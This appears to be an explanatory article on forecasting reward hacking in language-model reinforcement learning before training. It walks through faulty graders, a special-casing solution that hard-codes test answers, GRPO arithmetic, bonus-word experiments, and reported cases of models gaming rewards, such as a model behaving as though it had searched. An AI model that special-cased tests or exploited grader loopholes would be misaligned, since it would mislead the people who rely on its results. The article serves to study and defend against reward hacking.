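# Predicting reward hacking from the reward code before training

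## What reward hacking is, and what can be checked before a training run

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system earns its reward in a way that does not accomplish the task its designers had in mind. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system produces outputs, the outputs are scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For language models that write code or solve mathematics problems, the scorer is often a program that runs tests or compares a final answer with a stored one, then returns a number. Because that program exists before training starts, its owners can check it for wrong answers that it would accept. They would like to use such flaws to predict what the model will learn, but researchers disagree about how well this works.

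### The training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Training changes those probabilities. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt by the policy at one task. The *reward code*, which many papers call a grader or a verifier, is the program that scores the rollout. In each training step, the software picks a batch of tasks, samples several rollouts for each, scores them with the reward code, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scoring rollouts more likely. The next step samples from the adjusted policy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, train for 300 steps with 32 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task, so even this fairly small run scores nearly 77,000 rollouts.

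A policy doesn't need access to the reward code to exploit a flaw in it. Repeated feedback is enough, as Ray (2026) points out in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*. Once the policy produces an output that happens to fit the flaw, the score makes that output more common.

Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether it requires a change during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, writes $r^*(x,y)$ for what the developers want from output $y$ on task $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the reward that the training run gives. It defines reward hacking as a shift of probability towards outputs that maximise $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ gets worse. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of coding tasks, uses a looser definition, in which the model obtains high reward through a loophole without accomplishing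 the intended task. Suppose that wrong programs receive a small, steady share of the reward throughout training and the model's real ability never suffers. This is reward hacking throughout under the looser definition, but arguably not under the survey's. The looser definition is more convenient for inspection before training because it applies to a single output.

### One task, three tests

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) contains a small Python exercise, common in coding datasets, that asks for a function to check whether one list occurs inside another as an unbroken run. Here is a version with new numbers. The prompt includes three tests, and the reward code runs the same three and gives a reward of 1 if all pass.

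```python
assert is_sublist([1, 2, 3, 4], [2, 3]) == True
assert is_sublist([1, 2, 3, 4], [2, 4]) == False
assert is_sublist([5, 6], [7]) == False
```

An honest solution slides a window along the longer list:

```python
def is_sublist(lst, sub):
    n = len(sub)
    return any(lst[i:i+n] == sub
               for i in range(len(lst) - n + 1))
```

A *special-casing* solution recognises the test input and returns the expected answer:

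```python
def is_sublist(lst, sub):
    if lst == [1, 2, 3, 4] and sub == [2, 3]:
        return True
    return False
```

Both functions pass all three tests and earn a reward of 1. On a fourth input, `[8, 9]` and `[9]`, the honest function returns True and the other returns False, but the reward code doesn't test that input.

Real examples look much the same. Deng and colleagues print a rollout for a grid-colouring problem in which the code returns stored numbers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size. In software repair, where the model must write a patch for an existing program, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a patch that sets the required variables only for the literal file names in the test.

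A third function has an ordinary bug that nobody would call cheating. It finds the first place in `lst` where the first element of `sub` occurs, and compares the two lists only there. It passes the three tests, so the reward code gives it the same reward as the special-casing. But given `[2, 5, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3]`, it stops at the first 2, which is followed by a 5, and wrongly returns False. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies programs of this type, which read as honest attempts but are incorrect. It uses MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, so three is a realistic number of tests for the example above.

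A *loophole* is a flaw that lets a wrong output earn reward, and an *exploit* is an output that earns reward through a loophole. Neither term implies that the model intended anything. A *false positive* is a wrong output that the reward code accepts. In Ray's notation, $A(c)$ is whether an output $c$ is accepted and $T(c)$ is whether it is truly correct, so a false positive has $A(c)=1$ and $T(c)=0$.

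Reward code can also have loopholes outside the tests, because it has to extract the answer from the model's text, start the program, enforce a time limit and interpret the result. Someone who read only the three assertions would miss these loopholes. *Shallow Beliefs* covers an exploit that ends the program with a success code before any test has run. In one of Deng and colleagues' environments, the prompt names `run_tests()` as the grading function but doesn't include its code, so the model can supply its own `run_tests()`.

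### How the scores change the policy

Most of the experiments on this subject train with GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO judges each rollout against the other rollouts on the same task. If the policy produces $G$ rollouts and the reward code gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

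A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from moving the policy further. The original method also has a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the model it started from. Lyu et al. and Zhang both train without that penalty.

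The arithmetic is easy when the reward is 0 or 1. Take a group of eight in which one rollout passes. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the passing rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. Now let seven pass and one fail. Each passing rollout gets only +0.38. In general, if a share $q$ of the group passes, a passing rollout earns $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gives slightly smaller values.)

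On a task that the policy can hardly solve, a special-casing rollout may be the only one of eight that passes. Its advantage is then seven times what it would be on a task where seven of eight pass, and the same update lowers the probability of the honest failures. When honest and special-casing rollouts both pass, the advantage does not distinguish them, as Zhang notes. If all eight rollouts get the same score, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this happens however many of the rollouts were wrong. A group of eight exploits therefore neither reinforces the exploit further nor corrects it.

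Unlike random scoring errors, which tend to cancel out over thousands of rollouts, a loophole in a test suite lets the same wrong program pass every time a rollout produces it. Zhang calls this a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task.

### Four kinds of audit

A *pre-run audit* is any check made before the training run starts. The four main kinds differ in how much has to run.

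The easiest check is to read the reward code. For the three-test task this takes a minute. The code tries three inputs, the prompt displays all three, and there is no hidden test, so a lookup table will pass. Loopholes like this are easy to find by reading because they follow from the structure of the program. A reader is less likely to find the first-occurrence bug, because they have to imagine the mistaken program before they can notice that no test would catch it. Some training runs also have little reward code to read. Lyu and colleagues study runs in which a language model scores the policy's answer by comparing it with a reference. Some of these judges mark a lone "{" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, which reading the source code would not reveal.

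The next kind of check runs the reward code on answers constructed for the purpose. Ray generates wrong answers by rule, including hard-coded test results, in a form of software testing called fuzzing that needs no graphics processor. Lyu and colleagues feed each judge a set of fixed strings on 471 problems and count how often it accepts them. Rajan has a language model write patches meant to pass a repair task's tests without fixing the fault, then runs them; the checks on 49 tasks cost $14.36 in model calls. All of these methods need an independent standard of correctness, since an answer that passes may simply be right. Rajan compares each passing patch with the *reference solution*, the known correct fix (called the gold patch in software repair). Ray uses a stricter version of the verifier and acknowledges that it is a stand-in for correctness and proves nothing. Stricter standards can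 also be wrong, as Zhang found when some of the extra tests he used as a check rejected correct code.

The third kind of audit uses the policy itself, unlike reading the code or testing it with constructed answers. The auditor samples rollouts from the untrained policy, scores them with the reward code, and checks the accepted ones with a more reliable test. Zhang draws 16 samples per task and computes the fraction of those passing the original tests that fail a much larger test suite. Lyu and colleagues draw a total of 4,000 samples, about 5% of what one of their training runs generates, and measure how often each known exploit appears, which is the policy's *propensity* for that exploit.

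A small sample of rollouts can easily miss a rare exploit. If the policy produces an exploit once in a thousand rollouts, sixteen samples on one task will contain it less than 2% of the time, while four thousand samples pooled over many tasks with the same propensity will contain it about 98% of the time. A training run of 77,000 rollouts would produce it about 77 times even if training did nothing to encourage it. A handful of clean samples is therefore weak evidence that a task has no rare exploits. Pooling helps if the exploit takes the same form everywhere, such as a stock phrase or an early exit, but helps much less if each task needs its own exploit.

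The last kind of check is to run small trial trainings and watch for reward hacking. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from a company that sells training infrastructure, says a trial on a one-billion-parameter model costs $0.64 and takes half an hour. Deng and colleagues fit a simulator to ten training runs of a small model to forecast runs of a model several times larger. These trials still count as checks before training because the expensive run has not begun, but they assume that the small run resembles the large one in the ways that matter. The ordering of checks by cost is also only rough, since one $0.64 trial is cheaper than Rajan's attack on 49 tasks. Trials become expensive when someone needs many of them or needs to run them at a realistic size.

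Only the first of these is *static analysis* in the programmer's sense of examining code without running it. The literature on reward hacking uses "static" more loosely. Zhang calls his procedure a "static audit" because it involves no training, although it samples a model and executes everything the model writes. Lyu and colleagues use "static probes" for their fixed strings, which belong to the second kind. A claim that a static audit predicted reward hacking may therefore rest on more than a reading of the reward code, so it is worth checking what was run.

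### Four questions in one

"Will this reward be hacked?" sounds like one question and contains at least four.

1. Does a loophole exist? This concerns the task and the reward code alone. For the three-test exercise the answer is yes, whichever model trains on it.
2. Will this policy use it? That depends on what the policy tends to produce and on what else earns reward. A model that nearly always writes the sliding window will rarely special-case, and will gain little when it does.
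3. When? Deng and colleagues define the *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are exploits. If $H_t$ is the share of exploits at step $t$, the onset is the smallest $t$ with $H_t \ge 0.5$. Repeated runs of the same recipe reach it at different steps, so they try to forecast a distribution. Other papers draw the line elsewhere: Lyu and colleagues date exploitation from a rise of five percentage points that lasts for two successive evaluations, which will normally come a good deal earlier.
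4. With what harm? The least of it is a reward curve that overstates the model's progress. The model may also learn less of the real skill than it would have from sound tests. Wang and colleagues review evidence for something worse, in which shortcuts learned in training spread into deception and other misbehaviour elsewhere.

A yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. Reading the reward code and running it on constructed answers help answer the first, because neither involves the policy. Samples from the untrained policy begin to answer the second. The third requires some account of how training changes the policy from step to step, so people who try to answer it use trial runs. The fourth requires measuring ability or behaviour without relying on the reward code, because that code is in doubt.

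Ray, Prime Intellect and Zhang each start from a different one of these questions. Ray holds that reward code is software like any other, and that a team can find and fix its false positives before training. Prime Intellect partly agrees but calls reward hacking "a dynamics problem", because whether a given reward function leads to hacking depends on how learnable the real task is and what the model already tends to produce. Zhang trained the same models on weak and stronger tests, and concludes that an audit that takes few resources can find the tasks where wrong answers will be rewarded but can't predict how much damage they will do.

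## The view that loopholes can be read from the reward code

The case for reading reward code starts with the fact that it is ordinary software. Programmers have long made mistakes in parsing text, comparing values and running tests, most of them familiar. Someone who knows these mistakes can look for them in a new verifier before training, much as a security reviewer checks a web application for known weaknesses.

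According to this argument, training should eventually find a bug that earns reward, because a loophole keeps rewarding the same wrong output and even a small run scores tens of thousands of rollouts. If this is right, anyone who can see in the code an easy wrong output that earns full reward can predict that the policy will learn to produce it.

The view can hold even if readers miss some loopholes, as long as most of the loopholes that matter in practice belong to known kinds. Ray argues roughly this, and supports it with a list of eleven common verifier bugs and an experiment on them.

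### Five faulty graders

The graders below are simplified. The first four have faults from Ray's list, and the last has a fault from a training environment that Deng and colleagues use. A comment in each marks the line that causes the fault.

**Accepting the first number**

```python
def grade_math(output, gold):
    numbers = re.findall(r"-?\d+", output)
    return bool(numbers) and int(numbers[0]) == gold   # fault
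```

The last line compares the stored answer with the first number anywhere in the output. If the question is "What is 7 + 5?", the output "12 is too low, so the final answer is 15" gets full reward. The correct output "7 + 5 = 12" gets nothing, because its first number is 7. Ray's stricter verifier checks only an answer that the output marks as final.

**Checking fields but not their contents**

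A tool call is a message a model generates to have another program do something. Models usually write it in JSON, a text format made up of named fields, or keys.

```python
def grade_call(output, gold):
    call = json.loads(output)
    return all(key in call["args"] for key in gold["args"])   # fault
```

Suppose the task is to book a meeting with Ana at 10:00 on Tuesday. The grader checks that the tool call has fields for a person, a day and a time, but doesn't check their values. A call that books Ben for midnight on Friday passes. So does a call to the wrong tool, as long as it has those fields.

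**Running only the visible tests**

```python
def grade_code(program, task):
    return all(passes(program, test)
               for test in task.tests_shown_in_prompt)   # fault
```

The sublist exercise, where a lookup table for three inputs was enough, has the same fault, and so does one of Deng and colleagues' environments. The variable name makes the fault obvious here. If the programmer had called the list `task.tests`, a reader would have to compare the tests in the dataset with the prompt to notice anything wrong.

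**Treating printed text as a result**

```python
def grade_printed(program, test):
    text = run_and_capture_output(program, test.input)
    return test.expected in text   # fault
```

The `in` operator checks whether the expected answer occurs anywhere in the program's printed output, so a program that always prints "True False" passes every test whose expected answer is True or False. Ray's strict version requires the function to return the exact value. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), discussed below, the problem is in the grading procedure itself. But printed output is a known risk, and *ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark for cybersecurity agents, sends some of its results to the grader through a separate channel to avoid it.

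**Letting the submission define its own grader**

```python
def grade_submission(code):
    scope = {}
    exec(code, scope)
    return scope["run_tests"]()   # fault
```

`exec` runs the submitted code and stores any functions it defines in `scope`. The last line then looks up `run_tests` there, so a submission can set its own score by defining a `run_tests` that always returns True.

The rest of Ray's list contains smaller mistakes of the same sort:

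| Task | Fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | No marker required | The verifier accepts a number that the output never gives as its final answer |
| Maths | Contradictions ignored | An output can give two different final answers |
| Maths | Loose tolerance | A wrong number passes if it is close to the right one |
| Tool calls | Extra fields ignored | A call can include fields that nobody asked for |
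| Tool calls | Duplicate fields | A call gives one field twice, and the parser keeps only one value |
| Tool calls | Embedded JSON | The verifier picks a valid call out of surrounding text |
| Code | No time limit | A program that never finishes can hang the verifier |

Duplicate fields are harder to spot than the others, because `json.loads(output)` looks harmless unless the reader knows that Python's JSON library silently keeps the last value when a field is repeated.

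Fixed rules can automate part of this reading. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed reported exploits in benchmarks for AI agents and sorted their causes into eight classes, including weak string matching and running the model's text as code. The paper's auditing tool, BenchJack, gives a coding agent these classes and a set of static-analysis rules. A rule can find every use of `eval()`, a command that runs text as code, by searching for the word. But the paper found that fixed rules cover logic errors poorly, so the coding agent does most of the inspection.

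The same limit applies to the five graders. A search for `exec` would flag the last one, but `grade_call` contains no suspicious command. To see its fault, a reader has to know that a meeting with Ben is no use to someone who wanted to see Ana. "Reading the code" therefore has to mean reading by a person or a language model that understands the task. The checklist that accompanies BenchJack suggests that such a reader ask, for every input to the scorer, what would happen if the model controlled it. It also recommends submitting an empty answer to every task, which takes no ingenuity and reveals a fault in any task that scores above zero.

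### Ray's paired verifiers

Ray tested whether known bugs produce loopholes that a simple search can use. He wrote a faulty verifier and a strict one for each of three kinds of task: simple arithmetic, JSON tool calls and short Python functions. Both verifiers scored the same generated answers, including self-contradictory arithmetic and tool calls with the wrong values. Any answer that only the faulty verifier accepted therefore pointed to a specific bug.

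The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts. Ray repeated the test ten times with different samples, and found these averages:

| Task | Wrong answers per repetition | Faulty verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths | 120 | 0.832 | 0 |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 0.869 | 0 |
| Code | 100 | 0.557 | 0 |

He then repaired the faulty verifiers one check at a time. The counts below are the wrong answers that still passed after each repair:

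| Task | Wrong answers accepted as checks accumulate |
|---|---|
| Maths, of 120 | 100 at first → 28 after requiring a final-answer marker → 28 after checking for contradictions → 0 after tightening the numerical comparison |
| JSON, of 500 | 437 at first → 374 after checking the tool name → 187 after checking values → 124 after rejecting extra fields → 62 after rejecting duplicates → 0 after requiring an exact JSON object |
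| Code, of 100 | 55 at first → 26 after requiring exact return values → 0 after adding hidden tests |

A single repair can remove most of the false positives, which is probably the study's most useful result for a team with limited time. In maths, the marker alone removed 72 of 100. The contradiction check removed none, but Ray added it after the marker, and it might have removed some if it had come first. The same is true of two further checks on code, for function names and time limits, which had no false positives left to remove.

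Ray reworded the wrong answers while keeping the underlying mistake, and this made little difference. The faulty verifiers still accepted answers that the strict ones rejected in 51% of all maths cases, 89% of tool calls and 53% of code cases. Blocking the exact text of a known exploit therefore does not fix much.

Ray also measured how quickly a search with no access to the source code finds an exploit. The search submitted answers from a fixed pool of templates and saw only the rewards. It found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 maths trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries in every trial. It found no exploits against the strict verifiers.

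Those figures depend as much on the pool as on the verifiers. If each query were an independent random draw, finding an exploit within two draws 94% of the time would mean that about 75% of the maths templates were exploits, since $1-(1-0.755)^2 \approx 0.94$. For tool calls, the share would be about 86%. A language model that rarely produces a given exploit would need far more tries to find it.

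For a small imitation of reinforcement learning, Ray gave each template $k$ an adjustable number that determines its probability $p_k$. In the standard form of the update he used, that number changes on average in proportion to

$$p_k\,(r_k-\bar r)$$

where $r_k$ is the template's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward at the current probabilities. A correct answer and an exploit that both earn 1 differ only in $p_k$, so whichever template is more common gains faster.

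This learner reached an average reward of 0.972 when trained on the faulty maths verifier, but the strict verifier accepted only 0.169 of its answers. On tool calls, the average reward was 1.000 and the strict acceptance rate was 0.178. When the strict verifier supplied the reward instead, the two measures were equal, at 0.906 for maths and 0.916 for tool calls. This is good evidence that reward feedback can amplify false positives when the starting pool contains plenty of them. The results don't show how often a language model's own outputs would contain them.

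### What planted bugs can show

Ray acknowledges that he planted the bugs, generated the answers from templates and trained no language model. His false-positive rates depend on which wrong answers he generated, so 0.869 does not estimate the share of real tool-call verifiers with a bug or the share of rollouts that would exploit one. Evidence about how common such faults are has to come from audits of existing tasks, such as Rajan's work on software repair.

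Each strict verifier checks for the mistakes that the answer generator makes, so its score of zero isn't very surprising and doesn't prove that it has no other loopholes. The main tool-call and code tests also contained no correct answers, so a verifier that rejects everything would have scored zero too. A smaller test on 20 Python programs is more reassuring, because the strict verifier rejected all 16 wrong programs and accepted all four correct ones, while the faulty one accepted all 20.

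In one part of the study, Ray ran math-verify, an existing open-source checker for mathematical answers, on 60 wrong and 40 correct answers from his collection. It accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. All ten contain the right value somewhere in the text but never mark it as the final answer. Ray describes this as a mismatch with his own stricter rule, and a team that only wants the right value to appear might not call it a bug.

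A second, stricter checker, built on the SymPy mathematics library, accepted none of the 60 wrong answers, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for math-verify. In another replay, jsonschema, a library that checks the format of JSON data, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls. But it couldn't parse any of them, so the replay didn't test whether it could tell a good call from a bad one.

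The existing maths checker had one questionable acceptance rule, a much smaller problem than the planted bugs, which let through 83% of wrong answers. This finding still supports the advice to test a verifier before training on it. However, Ray's evidence comes from running verifiers on constructed answers. A reader could have found each planted bug in the source, but the study doesn't measure how often readers would.

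Finding a loophole also doesn't guarantee a lasting repair. Wang, Li and colleagues had a coding agent patch the ten benchmarks that BenchJack audited. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again, and only four of the patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. The benchmarks that were hard to repair had deeper design problems, such as running the model's work and the evaluator in the same process. On the four better-designed benchmarks, up to three rounds of patching reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10%. Ray's stepwise repairs look easier because he knew where all the bugs were.

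*Training a misaligned reward seeker* provides evidence from a real language model that optimisation finds bugs that increase reward. It describes large-scale reinforcement learning of an "Opus-class" model, meaning one comparable to Anthropic's large Opus models, on many production environments vulnerable to reward hacks. The model learned to reward hack, which makes it hard to dismiss Ray's amplification result as peculiar to template pools. But a run with many loopholes can produce reward hacking even if the model never finds some of them, so this evidence supports a forecast for the whole collection of loopholes better than a forecast for any one bug.

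### Scanning the model's output instead

Some advice on preventing reward hacking recommends static analysis of the program the model submits, rather than of the reward code. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* is guidance for AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly in search of a higher score. It recommends parsing each submission into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, searching it for forbidden names, and giving no score to any submission that contains one. The forbidden names include `eval`, `exec`, and `sys` and `os`, which give access to the running program and the operating system.

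This scan works only on existing submissions, so it can stop an exploit from earning reward but can't predict before training whether the policy will produce one, as an inspection of the reward code is supposed to do. Once a team adds the scan to its grader, the scan is also reward code that someone has to check.

Such a scan would miss the special-casing function from the sublist exercise because it uses no forbidden name. Google Cloud also suggests running each function twice on the same input to catch random behaviour, but a lookup table gives the same result both times. Another suggestion is to suspect hard-coding when a program finishes in microseconds, though a legitimate solution might also finish that quickly on lists of four numbers. Testing the winning program on held-out data would catch the lookup table, but only after the search has finished.

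The guidance also recommends keeping the scoring logic in a file the model can't see. This makes copying from the grader harder, but a policy can still find a false positive from the rewards alone.

One of the risks Google Cloud lists does come directly from the reward formula. Suppose the score subtracts a penalty for breaking a constraint:

$$\text{objective}=\text{score}-w\times\text{penalty}$$

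Breaking the constraint gives a net gain whenever it raises the score by more than $w\times\text{penalty}$. If $w$ is 2 and the penalty is 1, a violation that raises the score by 3 gives a net gain of 1 point. Anyone can read that condition from the formula, but not whether a program exists that gains those 3 points, or whether the search will find it. A related problem occurs when the search raises one easy part of a weighted score but not the others. For that problem, Google Cloud suggests that setting the weights may take two or three trial runs.

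### Faults in real training

Experiments with planted bugs don't show whether someone reading the code could have caught the reward faults that laboratories run into. OpenAI has published two cases that seem relevant, but neither settles the question.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", which it calls a new form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator and behaved as though it had searched. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card lists what appears to be the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Neither the paper's account nor that label identifies a faulty line of reward code, so they can't show whether reading the code would have prevented the behaviour.

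The paper tests another kind of forecast. Williams and colleagues took the openings of real conversations, had a model awaiting release write the next response, and looked for misbehaviour. They conclude that this would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, though only after training. Predicting the frequency was harder. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between their simulation and the real product.

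In the other case, the reward at fault is known, though calling the behavior reward hacking is a stretch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. Investigators compared outputs that contained these words with outputs from the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with the words higher.

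OpenAI doesn't explain how it implemented that reward. If a language model did the scoring, the preference for goblins may not have appeared in any line a reviewer could read. The comparison that exposed this preference could have been run on sample outputs before training, but only if someone had thought to test for goblins.

*LEGO-RL*, which describes a system for training coding agents, has a better example of a readable bug. On some tasks, the grader itself applied the reference patch before judging the agent's work. The paper reports an incidence of 2.5% before the developers added defences. A reviewer who followed the grading procedure step by step should be able to see this bug, since the correct fix should be in the program under test only if the agent wrote it.

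Even here, a policy may not learn to use a bug that earns reward. If the grader's patch makes every rollout pass, a careful solution and an empty submission earn the same reward, so the task contributes nothing to a GRPO update.

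## The view that training dynamics decide whether a loophole is used

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between rollouts, so the effect of a loophole depends on both the reward code and the policy's other outputs. Prime Intellect bases its account of reward hacking on this. It accepts that vague or fragile reward functions contribute to the problem, but thinks the advice to "just make your rewards better" is of limited use, because the same gap between reward and intention can lead to hacking in one run and not in another.

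Suppose two teams train models with the three-test grader from the sublist exercise. One team's model nearly always solves the exercise honestly, while the other's is weaker and usually fails. A reviewer who read the grader would give both teams the same warning, but only the second team is likely to need it, because a lookup table earns more reward than honest attempts only when those attempts fail.

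### A hidden bonus for one word

Prime Intellect tested the idea on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, in runs of 100 steps with a batch size of 128. *Advanced Configurations*, a guide to Prime Intellect's training service, defines batch size as the number of rollouts per batch. The guide's sample settings use eight rollouts per task.

In most of the experiments, the model had to write a short text under rules that a program can check. One prompt asks for a piece on the benefits of exercise in exactly five sentences, with no commas, with the word "energy" at least twice, and with a different first letter for each sentence. The program turns these checks into a *visible reward*, usually by averaging them. It also pays a bonus if the text contains a chosen word, such as "silver", which the prompt never mentions:

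$$\text{reward}=(1-w)\times\text{visible}+w\times\text{hidden}$$

The hidden part is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ is the weight of the bonus. Counting exploits takes no judgement, and because "silver" has nothing to do with exercise, a large rise in its frequency almost certainly comes from the bonus.

### How rare an exploit can be

To study rarity, Prime Intellect dropped the rules and asked for a story about an ancient forest. Each of six runs gave the bonus for a different word. A word's starting frequency is the share of stories that contained it before training.

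| Word | Starting frequency | Steps until half the stories contain it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100, still rising) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, and that rarity only delays it. Above a starting frequency of about 1%, it estimates that each doubling of the frequency shortens the delay by three to five steps. Below that, the effect is less regular. "Copper" and "ocean" finish almost together, while the single doubling between "Tuesday" and "copper" shortens the delay by more than 55 steps.

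The results may be untidy partly because there were so few sightings. All six percentages fit whole-number counts out of 640 stories, and no smaller sample fits them all. If 640 is right, "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One sighting in 640 is consistent with a true frequency anywhere between about 0.004% and 0.9%, so even the order of the three rarest words is uncertain. The runs are good evidence that a rare word can take over, but poor evidence of how much a word's rarity delays this.

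Rarity does set a practical limit, because training can't reinforce an exploit that never occurs. If the policy produces an exploit with frequency $f$, the chance that $n$ independent rollouts include at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

At 0.16%, a batch of 128 rollouts has an 18% chance of including the exploit, so the first one should turn up after five or six steps. At one in 100,000 the picture changes:

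| Starting frequency | One step (128 rollouts) | 100 steps (12,800 rollouts) | 76,800 rollouts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.16% | 18% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.13% | 12% | 54% |

The last column shows the size of the runs by Lyu and colleagues. A 95% chance of seeing the rarer exploit at least once requires about 300,000 rollouts, or 2,340 of Prime Intellect's steps. These figures hold only if the exploit's frequency stays constant until it first appears, but training on the honest task may raise or lower it before then. Deng and colleagues also find that more rollouts per prompt can make reward hacking start earlier, as expected from this arithmetic.

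So "no safe rarity" holds for a run of unlimited length, but a real run may well end before a very rare exploit appears. EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, likewise argues in a study of early signs of reward hacking that a run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the exploit rate is many orders of magnitude too low for the number of completions. It adds that such low rates are hard to measure, and that an exploit nobody thought to look for may be more common than the measured ones.

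Rarity may also explain why the exploits that emerge tend to be crude. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong post on GRPO training with simple arithmetic, reports that the hacks were often lazy and obvious. According to the post, the model almost never generated cleverer hacks, so training could not reinforce them.

### From one sighting to a takeover

Once an exploit has appeared, its growth depends on the other rollouts in its group. In a group of eight with equal visible scores, a single rollout with the bonus word gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone pass. If four rollouts contain the word, each gets only 1.0. The advantage per exploit is therefore highest when exploits are rare, but the total across the group's exploits is larger with four than with one, at 4.0 compared with 2.65.

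*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With a 0-or-1 reward, a lone exploit gets an advantage of 0.875, and each of four exploits gets 0.5. The documentation for Prime Intellect's training software lists this variant as the default, but the report on the word experiments doesn't specify which version the experiments used.

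Both versions fit the course of the runs. Prime Intellect describes use of the word "silver" as almost absent at first, then climbing to about half in roughly 20 steps, then saturating. In every run where the exploit took over, the within-group variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the word passing 50%. This is mostly arithmetic, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is $q(1-q)$, which is largest when $q$ is a half. A team watching for the peak would see it when the takeover was already half complete.

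### When the honest task has nothing left to teach

The next experiment varied the difficulty of the visible task. The prompts and the bonus stayed the same, while the reward code counted the checks in different ways:

| How the code scores the visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the texts contain "silver" |
|---|---|---:|
| Every check must pass | stuck near 0 | 38 |
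| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the visible task was too hard for the model, and slowest when the model could steadily improve at it. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between gradients, the directions in which updates move the model's parameters. Each rollout provides very little information, roughly whether it did better or worse than its group. Most of that information concerns the rules when rollouts differ in how well they follow them, but when all rollouts score the same on the rules, only the bonus word makes their rewards differ.

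Prime Intellect doesn't give the weight $w$ of its bonus, so this example assumes 0.1. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight contains "silver". If all eight follow every rule, that rollout earns 1.0 and the other seven earn 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation gives it the full advantage of 2.65, and would do the same if the bonus were only a thousandth of the reward. Now suppose four rollouts have a visible score of 1.0 and four have 0.6, with "silver" in one of the weaker four. That rollout earns 0.64, below the group's average of 0.73. Its advantage is −0.54, so the update makes it less likely.

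This effect depends on the division. If the software only subtracts the average, the visible and hidden parts of the advantage add together, and large variation in the visible task's reward doesn't shrink the bonus's part. Competition would then need another cause, such as texts with the bonus word doing worse on the rules, or the optimiser rescaling each update to a roughly constant size. Competing gradients are a plausible explanation, but Prime Intellect doesn't isolate which of these mechanisms was at work.

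Prime Intellect added a ban on words containing the letter "v", which should have blocked the "silver" exploit, but the model took up "silver" more readily than before. The ban lowered the visible score the model could reach, because so many English words contain a "v". Once that score levelled off, the bonus was the main thing left to learn.

The formula shows why the ban was such a weak obstacle. With ten equally weighted checks, failing one lowers the reward by $0.1(1-w)$ and the bonus adds $w$, so including "silver" raises the reward whenever $w$ exceeds about 0.09. If the text already contains another word with the banned letter, such as "have" or "every", it has already failed the check, and adding "silver" brings no further penalty. A careful reader could work this out from the reward code before the run. It is harder to predict that the ban would speed up the exploit, because that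 depends on how well the model can write without the letter.

From these runs, Prime Intellect draws three conditions for an exploit to take over:

- The hidden reward varies between rollouts. If every rollout contains the word, or none does, the bonus has no effect on the update.
- The untrained policy has some chance, however small, of producing the exploit.
- The gradient from the visible reward doesn't dominate the combined gradient.

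A team can estimate all of these from samples of the untrained policy, but training changes them. In the run that averaged all the checks, the visible reward rose to 0.95. This left little room for further improvement, which weakened the competition that had suppressed the exploit.

### The same reward code, different outcomes

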